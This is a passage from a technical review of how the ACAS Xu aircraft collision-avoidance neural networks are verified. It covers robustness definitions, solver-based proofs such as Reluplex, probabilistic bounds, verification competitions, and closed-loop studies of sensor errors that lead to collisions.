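One might try to escape by adding an "undecided" output for states near a boundary. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport showed why this only moves the problem. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, starts from the story of an ass that starves because it stands midway between two bales of hay. Put the bales at positions 0 and 1, and let $A_t(x)$ be the ass's position at time $t$ if it starts at $x$. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so

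$$A_t(0)=0,\qquad A_t(1)=1$$

If $A_t(x)$ varies continuously with $x$, as classical physics implies, then for every time $t$, even one long enough for the ass to starve, there is a range of starting points from which it is still between the bales. Lamport concludes that no continuous physical system can guarantee a discrete choice within a fixed time when its input varies continuously.

He applies this to a driver who must either cross a railway line or wait for the train. A rule to stop whenever in doubt does not help, because the driver must still decide whether he is in doubt. An "undecided" output has the same weakness, since it too has a boundary with each ordinary advisory. A monitor that flagged every input near a boundary would also raise many false alarms. Random noise does not help either. It prevents anyone from starving the ass on purpose, but it is as likely to push an ass into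 the bad range as out of it.

Lamport extends the argument to an aeroplane approaching a balloon. The pilot can go round the balloon in any direction, so the choice is no longer discrete, but some starting positions still lead to a collision. His proof assumes that the aeroplane must eventually pass the balloon, and that if it starts far enough to one side, it passes on that side. An unmanned aircraft can turn away and circle, so these assumptions do not fully describe it.

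Digital systems mostly avoid this kind of indecision. A computer can stall when it samples a continuous signal, but Lamport explains that the probability of a stall falls exponentially with the time allowed, so a short wait makes it negligible. The network then returns an advisory in a fixed time. The remaining risk is reversing a decision. Lamport's driver starts to cross, hesitates, and switches between brake and accelerator. Similarly, ACAS Xu chooses an advisory every second, so an aircraft on the boundary between left and right could turn one way, then the other, and continue almost straight ahead.

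Lamport also observes that people hesitate when either choice would be acceptable. A cautious driver hesitates only if he has enough time to cross ahead of the train, but not so much that waiting would be silly. If both advisories were acceptable at every boundary in a collision avoidance system, a change of advice there would do little harm, as long as the system then kept giving the same advisory.

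*DeepSafe* provides some evidence on whether the boundaries of an ACAS Xu network are like this. The researchers took about 2.7 million labelled inputs and split them into clusters until all the inputs in each had the same advisory. They shrank the clusters to stay clear of the edges, and used a solver to search the 40 densest for inputs at which another advisory scored better. The solver proved that 18 clusters contained no such inputs and found counterexamples in 6. The network's developers advised keeping the relative heading and both speeds close to those of correctly handled inputs, so the researchers fixed these three and let only distance and bearing vary. Counterexamples remained in 4 clusters.

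The ACAS Xu experts dismissed these counterexamples as "small-range or border cases". The published examples include strong left in place of strong right, strong right in place of strong left, and strong right in place of clear of conflict. Each is a bigger change than one from weak left to strong left. The experts may still be right. In some encounters a left turn and a right turn work equally well, and if "small-range" means that the intruder was already very close, it may have been too late for either. But a wrong turn at short range also leaves the least time to recover. An error near a boundary can still be harmful, so judging these cases requires knowing how much worse the wrong turn was.

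### Which changes to allow

Some definitions allow the advice to change where the network's confidence is low. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) counts two nearby inputs as a violation only if they get different labels and the network has high confidence about at least one of them. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) is more permissive and requires high confidence about both. The idea is that confidence should be low at a boundary between labels, because the top two scores tie there. If two nearby inputs get different labels with high confidence, the scores change steeply between them.

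This approach does not suit ACAS Xu well. A network may give similar confidence to turning hard left and turning hard right, and the definition would allow the advice to switch between them. Confidence also depends on the units of the scores. Software often converts scores to confidences with the softmax function, which makes each confidence proportional to the exponential of its score. In a choice between two advisories, a lead of 10 on the original ACAS Xu scale gives a confidence of 99.995 percent. After the standard rescaling, which divides the scores by 373.95, the same lead gives 50.7 percent, even though the advice is the same.

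Leino and Fredrikson instead specify which advisories may replace each other. They put the five advisories in order from strong left to strong right and allow changes only between neighbours. A point meets their relaxed property if its advisory stays the same within distance ε, or if the same two neighbouring advisories keep the top two scores throughout. The margin calculation can prove the latter: both advisories $j$ in the pair must beat each of the other three, $i$, by more than the scores can change,

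$$Q_j(x)-Q_i(x) > \varepsilon K_{ji}$$

A change from weak left to clear of conflict can therefore pass, and one from strong left to strong right cannot.

For their ACAS Xu experiment, Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs and labelled them with one of the public networks, because the official data were not public. With ε set to 0.01, they could not certify 19.5 percent of the points. Certification took one pass through the network, or milliseconds for a whole batch, while *DeepSafe*'s method had averaged 7.6 hours for each point it settled. The experiment does not show how much the relaxation helped, because it included no network trained for ordinary local robustness on the same data. They did make that comparison on satellite images, where allowing a few easily confused classes to replace each other reduced the uncertified share from 20.4 to 15.1 percent.

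Their ACAS Xu network matched its labels at only 85.8 percent of the points, although it had about two million weights and the public network that supplied the labels had about 13,000. The choice of ε is also questionable. Leino and Fredrikson picked 0.01 because the closest pair of points with different labels was about 0.02 apart. But the advisory regions touch, so that gap would shrink towards zero if they sampled more points. If their inputs used the standard scaling, 0.01 corresponds to a bearing error of 3.6 degrees, about half a typical TCAS antenna error.

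Neighbouring advisories usually differ less in their effect than those further apart. At 700 feet per second, one second of weak left followed by 20 seconds of straight flight puts an aircraft about 370 feet to the side of where clear of conflict would have taken it. For strong left and strong right, the difference is about 1,470 feet. But if a turn is already overdue, 370 feet can determine whether the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other. In a perfectly symmetrical head-on encounter, strong left and strong right should score the same, so the relaxed property would reject a harmless change between them.

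It is more informative to measure how much a mistaken advisory costs. If $s$ is the true state and $\hat a$ is the advisory chosen at the measured state, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=\max_b Q(s,b)-Q(s,\hat a)$$

Each score in the table includes the expected consequences of an advisory, so the loss measures how much worse the expected outcome is after one mistake if the system chooses well afterwards. The loss is near zero if the system advises "strong left" instead of "strong right" in the symmetrical encounter, but large if it advises "clear of conflict" instead of "weak left" when the turn is urgent.

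Score robustness limits this loss even where the advice changes. At the measured state, the chosen advisory scores at least as high as every other. If every score changes by less than ε between the measured and true states, the chosen advisory's score falls by less than ε and any other rises by less than ε, so the chosen advisory ends up less than 2ε behind. If the network's scores are also within η of the table's, the loss is less than 2ε + 2η. On the networks' output scale, ε = 0.01 limits the 2ε term to about 7.5 units of the original score. No useful system can be locally robust everywhere, but it can still keep the loss from every change of advice small.

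This approach is harder to apply to some networks. Christensen and colleagues got their best results by training networks to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the rest, which removes the information about how much worse the others are. For such a network, the loss has to come from the table. Where the penalty formula in the final version of the original ACAS Xu networks makes the score for "clear of conflict" drop, ε must be at least as large as the penalty.

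A small loss at each decision does not prevent flicker. Strong left and strong right may be equally good, but alternating between them every second cancels the turn. Alternating between weak left and clear of conflict still turns the aircraft, at half the intended rate on average. ACAS Xu reduces flicker by taking the previous advisory into account. In simplified form, the system switches from $a$ to $b$ only if

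$$Q_b(x) > Q_a(x)+c$$

where $c$ is a switching cost. The boundary for switching from left to right is then in a different place from the boundary for switching back, and the two are at least $2c/K_{ab}$ apart. If the score difference changes by 0.5 per degree and $c$ is 1.5, they are 6 degrees apart, and readings that vary by less than that cannot make the advice go back and forth.

Christensen and colleagues describe a stricter rule that forbids some transitions, such as a climb immediately after a strong descent. Both methods delay the correction of a mistaken first advisory. The delay matters little if the system advised weak left instead of clear of conflict, but a great deal if it advised strong left instead of strong right. They also help only with errors that vary from one reading to the next. If a persistent bearing error puts the intruder on the wrong side, a switching cost makes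 the system keep to the wrong turn for longer.

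## What proofs and tests on single decisions have found

Local robustness is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so testing samples cannot prove it. A solver can, because a ReLU network consists only of linear equations and simple either-or rules. Since 2017, researchers have used solvers to check individual decisions by the ACAS Xu networks. At most of the points they checked, small changes to the input did not alter the advice, but they have checked few points and have also found real errors.

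### How a solver proves that the advice cannot change

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced the first solver that could handle networks of this size. It works by searching for a counterexample. Suppose the network advises $a$ at the measured state $x_0$, and $b$ is one of the other four advisories. The solver tries to satisfy all of these conditions at once:

$$|x_i-x_{0,i}|\le\delta \qquad z_k=W_k\,y_{k-1}+c_k \qquad y_k=\max(0,z_k) \qquad Q_b(x)\ge Q_a(x)$$

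The first condition keeps the input $x$ within δ of the measured state. The next two describe the network's arithmetic, where $z_k$ holds the values that enter the ReLUs of layer $k$ and $y_k$ the values that leave them. The last requires $b$ to score at least as well as $a$. The networks in this study give better advisories lower scores, so for them the inequality is reversed. Any input that meets all the conditions is a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the advice cannot change to $b$ for any input within δ of the measured state. Four such results, one for each alternative advisory, prove local robustness at $x_0$.

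Every condition except the ReLU rule is linear, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly. Each ReLU adds a choice between two linear cases, either $z\ge 0$ with $y=z$ or $z\le 0$ with $y=0$, so $n$ ReLUs produce $2^n$ linear problems in the worst case.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network. Their proof builds logic puzzles out of ReLUs. If $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are each 0 or 1, then

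$$1-\max(0,\;1-q_1-q_2-q_3)$$

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, which makes it a logical "or". A method that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore be fast on all puzzles built from such parts, and nobody has found one.

Reluplex reduces the work by putting off the choice of cases. It extends the simplex method, which starts with values that break some of the limits and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's output temporarily not match its input. Katz and colleagues illustrate this by checking whether a tiny network that computes $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$, for $x$ between 0 and 1, can output 0.5 or more. The solver starts with every value at zero and raises the output to 0.5. The output no longer equals the sum of the two ReLUs, so the solver raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5 as well. That output no longer matches the ReLU's input, so the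 solver raises the input too, which forces $x$ to 0.5. The second ReLU receives −0.5 and correctly returns zero. All the constraints are now met, and the solver never had to split a ReLU into its two cases. On the real networks, it split a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

The solver also works out the range that each value can take. Suppose a ReLU receives $2x_1-x_2+0.5$, and both inputs lie within 0.018 of zero. The total then stays between 0.446 and 0.554, so the ReLU always passes its value on, and the solver can drop the case where it outputs zero. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10 percent of the ReLUs into cases, these ranges settled the rest. In a comparison on eight simple problems, Reluplex solved them all, the slowest in 93 seconds. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three within the four-hour limit, and none of the four general-purpose logic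 solvers solved more than two.

### Results for the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five points in one network, with five tolerances. The table converts each tolerance into the original units. The last column shows how long the proofs took at the fifth point, where they succeeded at every tolerance.

| Tolerance δ | Bearing error | Distance error | Points proved robust | Time for point 5 |
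|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.6° | 603 ft | 5 of 5 | 6 s |
| 0.025 | 9° | 1,507 ft | 5 of 5 | 221 s |
| 0.05 | 18° | 3,013 ft | 3 of 5 | 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | 27° | 4,520 ft | 3 of 5 | 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | 36° | 6,026 ft | 3 of 5 | 14,560 s |

At three of the points, the advice stays the same even if the bearing is wrong by 36 degrees and the distance by more than a mile. Large neighbourhoods take much longer to check because fewer ReLUs stay active or stay inactive throughout them.

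These results are less reassuring once the points are converted to physical distances and speeds. Ren, Chandrasekar and Murugesan (2019), in *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks*, reused the five points and listed their coordinates. The network they tested advised "clear of conflict" at all five. Under the networks' published scaling constants, the distances range from about 7,700 to 56,600 feet. At the first point, the intruder is 19,800 feet ahead, flying in the same direction and only 50 feet per second slower, so the ownship would need more than six minutes to catch up. A change of advice in such an encounter would probably be a false alarm. The five points do not test the dangerous case, in which a small error in the bearing makes the network stop advising an urgent turn.

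In their follow-up paper, Katz and colleagues tested how much the scores change. They fixed δ at 0.018 and again used five arbitrary points in one network.

| Allowed score change ε | In original score units | Points proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.02 | 7.5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.03 | 11.2 | 5 of 5 |

The scores at all five points therefore change by less than 0.03. Judged by the network's own scores, any resulting change of advice loses less than twice that, or about 22 original units. For the point that failed at 0.01 and 0.02, the last proof took 38,161 seconds (over ten hours) on one machine and 9,145 seconds on five.

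Ren and colleagues wanted the exact range of a score, whereas the other tests gave only a yes or no for a chosen ε. They used quantifier elimination, which rewrites a statement so that a variable drops out. For example, "there is an $x$ such that $y > x^2$" becomes "$y > 0$". For a network, the method removes the inputs and all the intermediate values, leaving a statement about the output alone. At the third point, with δ = 0.01, the score for "clear of conflict" changes by at most 0.00000651, which is less than a thousandth of the smallest ε in the follow-up. The method can also find the largest input tolerance δ that keeps the change within a given limit. For a limit of 0.000003, δ can be at most 0.0046, or a bearing error of about 1.7 degrees. The intruder at this point is nearly 47,000 feet away, so such a small change in the score is unsurprising.

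Exact ranges were practical only for very small neighbourhoods. The software took less than a few tens of seconds with six to eight undecided ReLUs, but one more could push the time past 1,000 seconds. At δ = 0.025, Ren and colleagues got no exact range at any of the five points within two hours. Their faster, approximate method gave a definite answer for only one point and returned "unknown" for the other four. Reluplex had already proved all five points robust at 0.025, so the "unknown" results show the limits of the approximation.

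Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to check ten requirements that cover whole regions of inputs. These regions include some of the urgent encounters missing from the robustness tests. Two of the requirements, φ3 and a similar one, forbid "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Katz and colleagues proved that all 42 networks they tested meet both. They also proved that one network always advises "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left.

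Other requirements failed. One required the network to advise either "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" when the previous advisory was "weak left" and the vertical separation was large. After about 11 hours, the solver found an input for which the network did neither. The lookup table gave different advice at that input, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so the developers planned to retrain the network. Training on the table's grid did not stop this network from departing from the table, which is good evidence for the second premise of the argument.

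Under another requirement, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. Of 36 networks, 35 broke this requirement, but Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. A counterexample shows that a network breaks a written requirement, but someone still has to decide whether the requirement was right.

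### Checking a network against its table

Irfan, Julian and colleagues tested robustness and accuracy together in *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance*. They trained 50 networks on an early prototype table for ACAS sXu, the version for small drones, and compared each network with the table over whole regions of the input space. They left out five networks for which the table always advises "clear of conflict", since a constant could replace them.

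For the other 45, the researchers grouped neighbouring grid points with the same advisory into boxes. They then used the solver Marabou to try to prove that the network gives the table's advisory everywhere in each box, including between the grid points. If Marabou found a counterexample, they divided the box into four and tried again, until the pieces were about 5 percent of the full range in each input. They call the share of the volume that passed the "robust percentage".

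The sample contained 36,375 boxes, about 1 percent of the total. Every network had counterexamples, but the median network passed in 99.66 percent of the volume, and the average was 97.68 percent. Forty-one networks passed in more than 95 percent of the volume, three more in over 80 percent, and one in only 67.03 percent.

These percentages may understate how often the networks follow the table, because one counterexample is enough to fail a whole piece, and a piece can span 18 degrees of relative heading. But they cover only the inside of the boxes. The researchers deliberately left out the gaps between boxes, where the table's advice changes and a small error is most likely to change the network's advice. Volume is also a poor measure of danger, because a huge box of distant, harmless encounters can count for more than a small one in which the ownship must turn at once. So 99.66 percent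 of the volume could leave out many of the dangerous encounters or almost none.

Still, this is much broader evidence than five points in one network. It also suggests that checking all the boxes is feasible. The networks have about 76,000 boxes each, or 3.4 million in all, and the average query took 14 seconds. At that rate, checking them all would take one machine about a year and a half, or a hundred machines less than a week.

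### How likely a bad advisory is

A single counterexample is enough to fail a robustness test, whether bad advice fills half the neighbourhood or a billionth of it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, measured the probability of a bad output instead:

$$\mathcal I=\int \mathbf 1\{s(x)\ge 0\}\;p(x)\,dx$$

Here $p(x)$ describes how likely each input is, and $s(x)$ is a score that reaches zero when the output becomes bad. For a collision avoidance network, $s$ could be the best score among the other advisories minus the correct advisory's score. The integral is the total probability of inputs that produce bad outputs.

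Random sampling usually misses rare failures, so Webb and colleagues search for them in stages. They draw 10,000 inputs and keep the 1,000 that come closest to failing. From these they generate 10,000 more that are at least as close, and again keep the closest 1,000. Each round divides the probability by ten, so a failure that appears only after six rounds has a probability of about one in a million.

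Webb and colleagues used ACAS Xu only as a motivating example, and ran their first experiment on a network that predicts whether two cars will collide. In that experiment, 172 of the 500 requirements had counterexamples. The staged method found counterexamples to all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling took about 3 minutes per requirement, drew 10 billion inputs, and missed the 8 rarest. When the staged method finds no counterexample, that is only statistical evidence that none exists. Webb and colleagues warn that it can miss counterexamples in a very small region, which makes it unsuitable where an adversary is looking for them.

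Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, replaced the estimate with guaranteed limits. Their method samples the inputs to find roughly where the outputs turn bad, and divides the space into boxes along that boundary. For each box it calculates limits on the network's outputs, which may prove that every output in the box is good or that every one is bad. The probability of a good output then lies between

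$$\sum_{\text{good boxes}} P(\text{box}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\sum_{\text{bad boxes}} P(\text{box})$$

and the difference between the two is the probability of the boxes that remain undecided. The method keeps dividing the most probable of these until none has a probability above one in 100,000.

Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks with normally distributed inputs, calculating lower and upper limits on the probability of a good output. The gap between the limits ranged from 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points, and each network took between 47 and 386 seconds with parallel computing. The best result put the probability between 98.5 and 100 percent. For another network the limits were 92.3 and 97.2 percent, so at least 2.8 percent of its outputs were bad by the definition used. An older method that repeatedly halves boxes did not finish any of the nine within two hours.

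The meaning of "bad" is unclear here. Katz and colleagues wrote the benchmark's second requirement to say that "clear of conflict" must never be the *worst* advisory for a distant, slower intruder. Li and colleagues describe it as a ban on "clear of conflict" being the *best* advisory, which would normally be correct advice for such an intruder. The figures are therefore better evidence of how well the method works than of how risky the networks are. The limits are also still wide. In simulation, the ACAS Xu networks had 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, and even the smallest gap between the limits is about a hundred times that. The two numbers measure different things, because a bad advisory usually does not lead to a collision, but a safety case would need much tighter limits and a distribution fitted to the actual sensors' errors.

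### Faster tools and larger networks

Since Reluplex, most of the progress in speed has come from better ways to calculate ranges. Many newer tools pass a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer instead of solving for individual values, and they divide the problem into cases only if the resulting output range is too wide to settle it. Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove an upper limit on the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slower intruder on 41 networks, and it ran out of time on four more. Ren and colleagues report that this requirement took Reluplex more than 123 hours in total, and took ReluVal, an early tool of the newer kind, about 4 hours.

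An annual competition has compared such tools since 2020, and one of its benchmarks is ACAS Xu, with 186 instances that each pair one network with one requirement. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time limits for all the instances in a benchmark may add up to at most six hours. For ACAS Xu that is an average of less than two minutes per instance, so a tool now gets credit only for answers that it finds far faster than Reluplex typically did. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing.

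The tool α,β-CROWN, which calculates ranges on graphics processors, came first in both the 2025 and 2026 competitions, and the number of ranked tools grew from seven to thirteen between them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 benchmarks include image classifiers such as VGGNet16, which has about 138 million weights, some ten thousand times as many as one ACAS Xu network. The tools can therefore at least process networks of that size, although they may not be able to prove every requirement on them. For a collision avoidance network with five inputs, deciding what to prove is now harder than handling the network's size.

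### What a proof leaves out

A local robustness proof covers only the inputs near one point. Each of the five inputs has a range of about one on the network's scale, so a box that extends 0.025 in every direction fills $0.05^5$ of the input space, or about three ten-millionths. The five boxes that Reluplex proved at this tolerance cover less than two millionths of one network's inputs, and there are 45 networks. Covering a single network with boxes of this size would take 3.2 million proofs. If each took 221 seconds, as the proof for the fifth point did, they would take about 22 years on one machine.

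The proof may also miss some of a point's real neighbours, because 180 and −180 degrees are the same heading but lie at opposite ends of the input range. The fourth of the five points has a relative heading of exactly −180 degrees, so with δ = 0.025 the proof leaves out the headings from 171 to 180 degrees.

Even at δ = 0.025, about one TCAS bearing in six would fall outside the tolerance if the errors were normally distributed, and the proof would not apply to it. For an aircraft that relies on satellite positions, the same tolerance may be far wider than necessary. Katz and colleagues left open how to choose the points and tolerances. Data from the aircraft's own sensors could resolve much of this problem.

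The network in a proof also differs from the one that runs on the aircraft. A proof usually treats weights and scores as real numbers with unlimited precision, while a computer rounds after every step, so its result can depend on the order of the steps. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Two processors that add up the same layer in a different order can therefore produce slightly different scores, and different advisories when the top scores are nearly tied.

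The solver may round too. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact fractions would be at least ten times slower. It checks the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer, so their "proofs" are, strictly speaking, very strong evidence. Some later tools try to provide that guarantee. PyRAT's developers, whose tool came third in both competitions, claim that its calculated ranges remain valid under floating-point arithmetic.

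Rounding caused trouble in the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a requirement, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as right. In 2026 the organisers began requiring the input to meet its limits exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer overrules another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues point out that results in borderline cases can still depend on the software and processor that run the network.

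For the ACAS Xu networks, 0.0001 corresponds to about 0.04 units of the original score. If the scores are accurate, a change of advice caused by so small a rounding error costs very little. Engineers can also guard against it by proving a little more than they need. The last condition in the solver's search becomes

$$Q_b(x)\ge Q_a(x)-m$$

where $m$ is larger than any difference that rounding could make between the two scores. If no input satisfies this, $a$ still wins after rounding. Someone has to establish $m$ for the actual network and processor, and repeat the check if either of them changes.

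## Whether a wrong advisory leads to a collision

A robustness proof covers one decision, but ACAS Xu decides again every second, and a later advisory can often make up for a wrong one. Open-loop analysis examines a single decision, while closed-loop analysis follows repeated decisions together with the aircraft's motion until the encounter ends. Closed-loop studies of the ACAS Xu networks have found some collisions caused by small sensor errors and others that happen even with perfect sensors.

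### What one wrong second costs

An aircraft flying at 700 feet per second might have to turn at 3 degrees per second to get out of an intruder's path. The table shows how far the turn moves it sideways in the time left.

| Time left | Turns correctly at once | Flies straight for 1 s, then turns | Turns the wrong way for 1 s, then the right way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 6,685 ft | 6,088 ft | 5,474 ft |
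| 10 s | 1,791 ft | 1,457 ft | 1,119 ft |
| 6 s | 654 ft | 456 ft | 255 ft |

If the aircraft turns the wrong way for one second with 10 or 20 seconds left, it still gets well clear of the 500-foot limit for a near mid-air collision. With 6 seconds left, the same mistake brings it inside the limit.

Julian and Kochenderfer calculated how late their simplified horizontal system, HCAS, can start to act. They proved that its networks avoid a near mid-air collision from any position where the ownship could fly straight for 24 seconds without coming within 2,000 feet of the intruder, whichever way the intruder is heading. With 20 seconds, the proof failed. Wrong advice does no lasting harm if it leaves the aircraft in this safe region and the later readings are accurate. *A Method for Formal Verification of Neural Network Collision Avoidance Controller* applies a similar idea to verification,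 with an algorithm that finds the critical states, where the choice of action determines future safety, so that an exhaustive check can be concentrated on them.

### The closed loop with and without noise

Let $x_i$ be the true state at second $i$, including the previous advisory, and let $N(x)$ be the advisory that the network picks at $x$. The function $h$ gives the state one second later. With perfect sensors, the encounter develops as

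$$x_{i+1}=h\big(x_i,\;N(x_i)\big)$$

With a sensor error $\delta_i$, it becomes

$$x_{i+1}=h\big(x_i,\;N(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

The aircraft always moves from its true position, so a sensor error affects its path only in the seconds when the error changes the network's advisory.

Suppose the network is locally robust at every state along a noise-free flight, meaning that no sensor error, up to the largest one, changes its advisory. The first advisory is then the same with or without noise, so the second state is the same too, and so is every advisory and state after it. So if the noise-free flight is safe, the noisy one is also safe.

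A network can't easily keep small input errors from changing its advice throughout a flight, because the advice has to switch from "clear of conflict" to a turn at some point. Noise near that point may start the turn a little early or late. Whether such changes together cause a collision depends on the rest of the encounter.

### The least error that causes a collision

Krish, Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Provable observation noise robustness for neural network control systems*, looked for the smallest sensor errors that could steer an aircraft into a collision. They measured each error as a fraction of the input's full range and took the largest error in any input. The noise of a whole path is the largest error at any step:

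$$D=\max_i \|\delta_i\|_\infty$$

For ACAS Xu, the search starts from a collision and works backwards. Any of the five advisories could have brought the aircraft to this point, and each implies a different state one second earlier. Each of those five states has five possible predecessors of its own, and so on, so tracing back ten seconds could produce nearly ten million paths.

For each branch, Krish and colleagues calculated the smallest sensor error that would make the network issue the advisory. If the network would issue it without any error, the result was zero. Otherwise they ran a solver, nnenum, on a box of readings around the true state. If the solver found a reading that produced the advisory, they tried a smaller box, and if not, a larger one. Fourteen runs are enough to narrow the full input range down to their tolerance of 0.01 percent, which is about 6 feet of distance or 0.04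 degrees of bearing.

The search always extends the branch that needs the least noise. Suppose one route back from the collision needs errors of 0.2 and then 0.9 percent, and another needs 0.5 and then 0.6 percent. The search follows the first route initially, but switches to the second because the first route's next step needs 0.9 percent. If the second route reaches a safe starting state, the answer is 0.6 percent. For ACAS Xu, Krish and colleagues stopped at a state from which the network would issue "clear of conflict" twice in a row, and they kept only starting states that would have been safe without noise.

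The result is the minimum noise for that collision state, up to the solver's tolerance. If another path to the same collision needed less than 0.6 percent noise at every step, the search would have followed all its branches before the 0.6 percent branch and reached that path's starting state before stopping. If the search is stopped early, the noise level it has reached is still a lower limit on the noise that any path to that collision needs.

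Krish and colleagues repeated the search for many collision states on a circle of 500 feet around the intruder. The lowest required noise was 0.63 percent, though a state between the ones they sampled could need less. They also tried Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next state to test. It got close to the minimum in about 110 searches, compared with more than 200 for random sampling, but it tended to settle on a state at 0.65 percent instead of the one at 0.63 percent. The required noise jumps from one collision state to the next in that area, while the method assumes that it varies smoothly.

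The searches also show which inputs matter most. In each row of the table, only the inputs listed could be wrong.

| Inputs with errors | Least noise found | In physical units |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, bearing and relative heading | 0.63% | 385 ft, 2.3° and 2.3° |
| Bearing and relative heading | 0.85% | 3.1° and 3.0° |
| Distance and bearing | 1.30% | 787 ft and 4.6° |
| Bearing | 1.38% | 4.96° |
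| Distance and relative heading | 2.14% | 1,301 ft and 7.7° |
| Relative heading | 2.25% | 8.1° |
| Distance | over 10% | over 6,076 ft |

Small errors matter most in bearing, which is also the input that a TCAS antenna measures worst. The antenna's typical bearing error is 6 to 7 degrees. The 2.3 degrees in the first row is about a third of that, and even the 4.96 degrees needed when bearing alone is wrong is below it. An aircraft that relies on antenna bearings can therefore expect errors this large in normal use. Distance errors hardly matter by themselves.

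### One bad reading or many

Every unsafe path that Krish and colleagues found needed noise at more than one step. Most of the ACAS Xu paths needed it at more than 75 percent of the steps, and the largest errors tended to come near the end. This suggests that the network usually recovers from one bad reading, but it doesn't prove that a single error is harmless. The search minimises the largest error on the path, regardless of how many steps need one. It would select a path with twenty errors of 0.6 percent over a path with one error of 2 percent, so an unsafe path with a single large error could exist and go unreported.

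If collisions do need errors at most steps, it matters a great deal whether the errors persist. Suppose that a path needs 15 bearing readings, each at least 4.96 degrees off to the same side, and that the errors are normally distributed with a typical size of 6.5 degrees. A single reading is that far off to one given side about 22 percent of the time. If every reading had a new, independent error, the chance of 15 in a row would be

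$$0.22^{15}\approx 10^{-10}$$

If the error stayed the same throughout the encounter, the chance would still be 22 percent.

Both figures are rough limits. The first is too low because most steps on a path need less than the largest error. The second is too high because the search can choose a new error every second, so a path may depend on the intruder appearing too far left at one moment and too far right at the next, which a constant error would not produce. Real antenna errors lie in between, since they persist from one reading to the next.

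With satellite-derived positions, an error of 100 feet across the line of sight shifts the bearing by 2.3 degrees or more only if the intruder is within about 2,500 feet. At a closing speed of 1,300 feet per second, that leaves about two seconds, too little time for a turn to change the outcome much. An aircraft with good satellite data would probably not have errors large enough, for long enough, to follow the worst path, though it might if its data on the intruder's heading were poor.

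Krish and colleagues also tested a formation-flying task in which the network chooses from 16 combinations of rudder and throttle. Input errors of about 7 percent were enough to bring the aircraft too close to its leader. When they fed the same erroneous inputs to a controller with continuous commands, the aircraft approached the distance limit but never crossed it. This fits the idea that sudden switches between commands make input errors more dangerous, but the two controllers also differed in other ways.

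### Collisions with perfect sensors

Collisions can happen even without sensor error. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks would avoid every near mid-air collision if measurements were exact, the intruder flew straight at constant speed, and the ownship followed every advisory immediately and perfectly.

Like Krish and colleagues, they worked backwards from the collision, but they used whole sets of states instead of single ones. They divided all possible collisions into about 1.27 million sets by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft were also converging vertically. For each set, they calculated exactly which states could have led to it one second earlier. They then had to determine which of those states would lead the network to issue the required advisory.

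To avoid analysing the network's layers, Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to the network. In their first attempt, they rounded positions to steps of 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run the network on each one. The search works backward from collisions one second at a time, keeping only the states for which the network gives the required advisory. If no states remain, the rounded system is safe. If the search reaches a state more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, where the system is not yet active, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

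Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran replayed each one on the original networks without rounding. If the collision disappeared, they halved one of the rounding steps and tried again. They proved that this process eventually either shows the rounded system to be safe or finds a collision in the original one.

It usually found a collision within a minute. In one case, the network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the ownship was slow and the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this, but short range may not be the whole explanation. An intruder at the top speed of 1,200 feet per second needs about 50 seconds to cover 60,760 feet, and an aircraft flying at only 100 feet per second can move about 1,900 feet sideways in a 30-second strong turn. An early turn would therefore leave enough room, at least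 in a head-on encounter.

In a second, more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the network turned the ownship back into it. A system can reduce total collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

In a third case, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing crossed the point where its value jumps between −180 and 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause.

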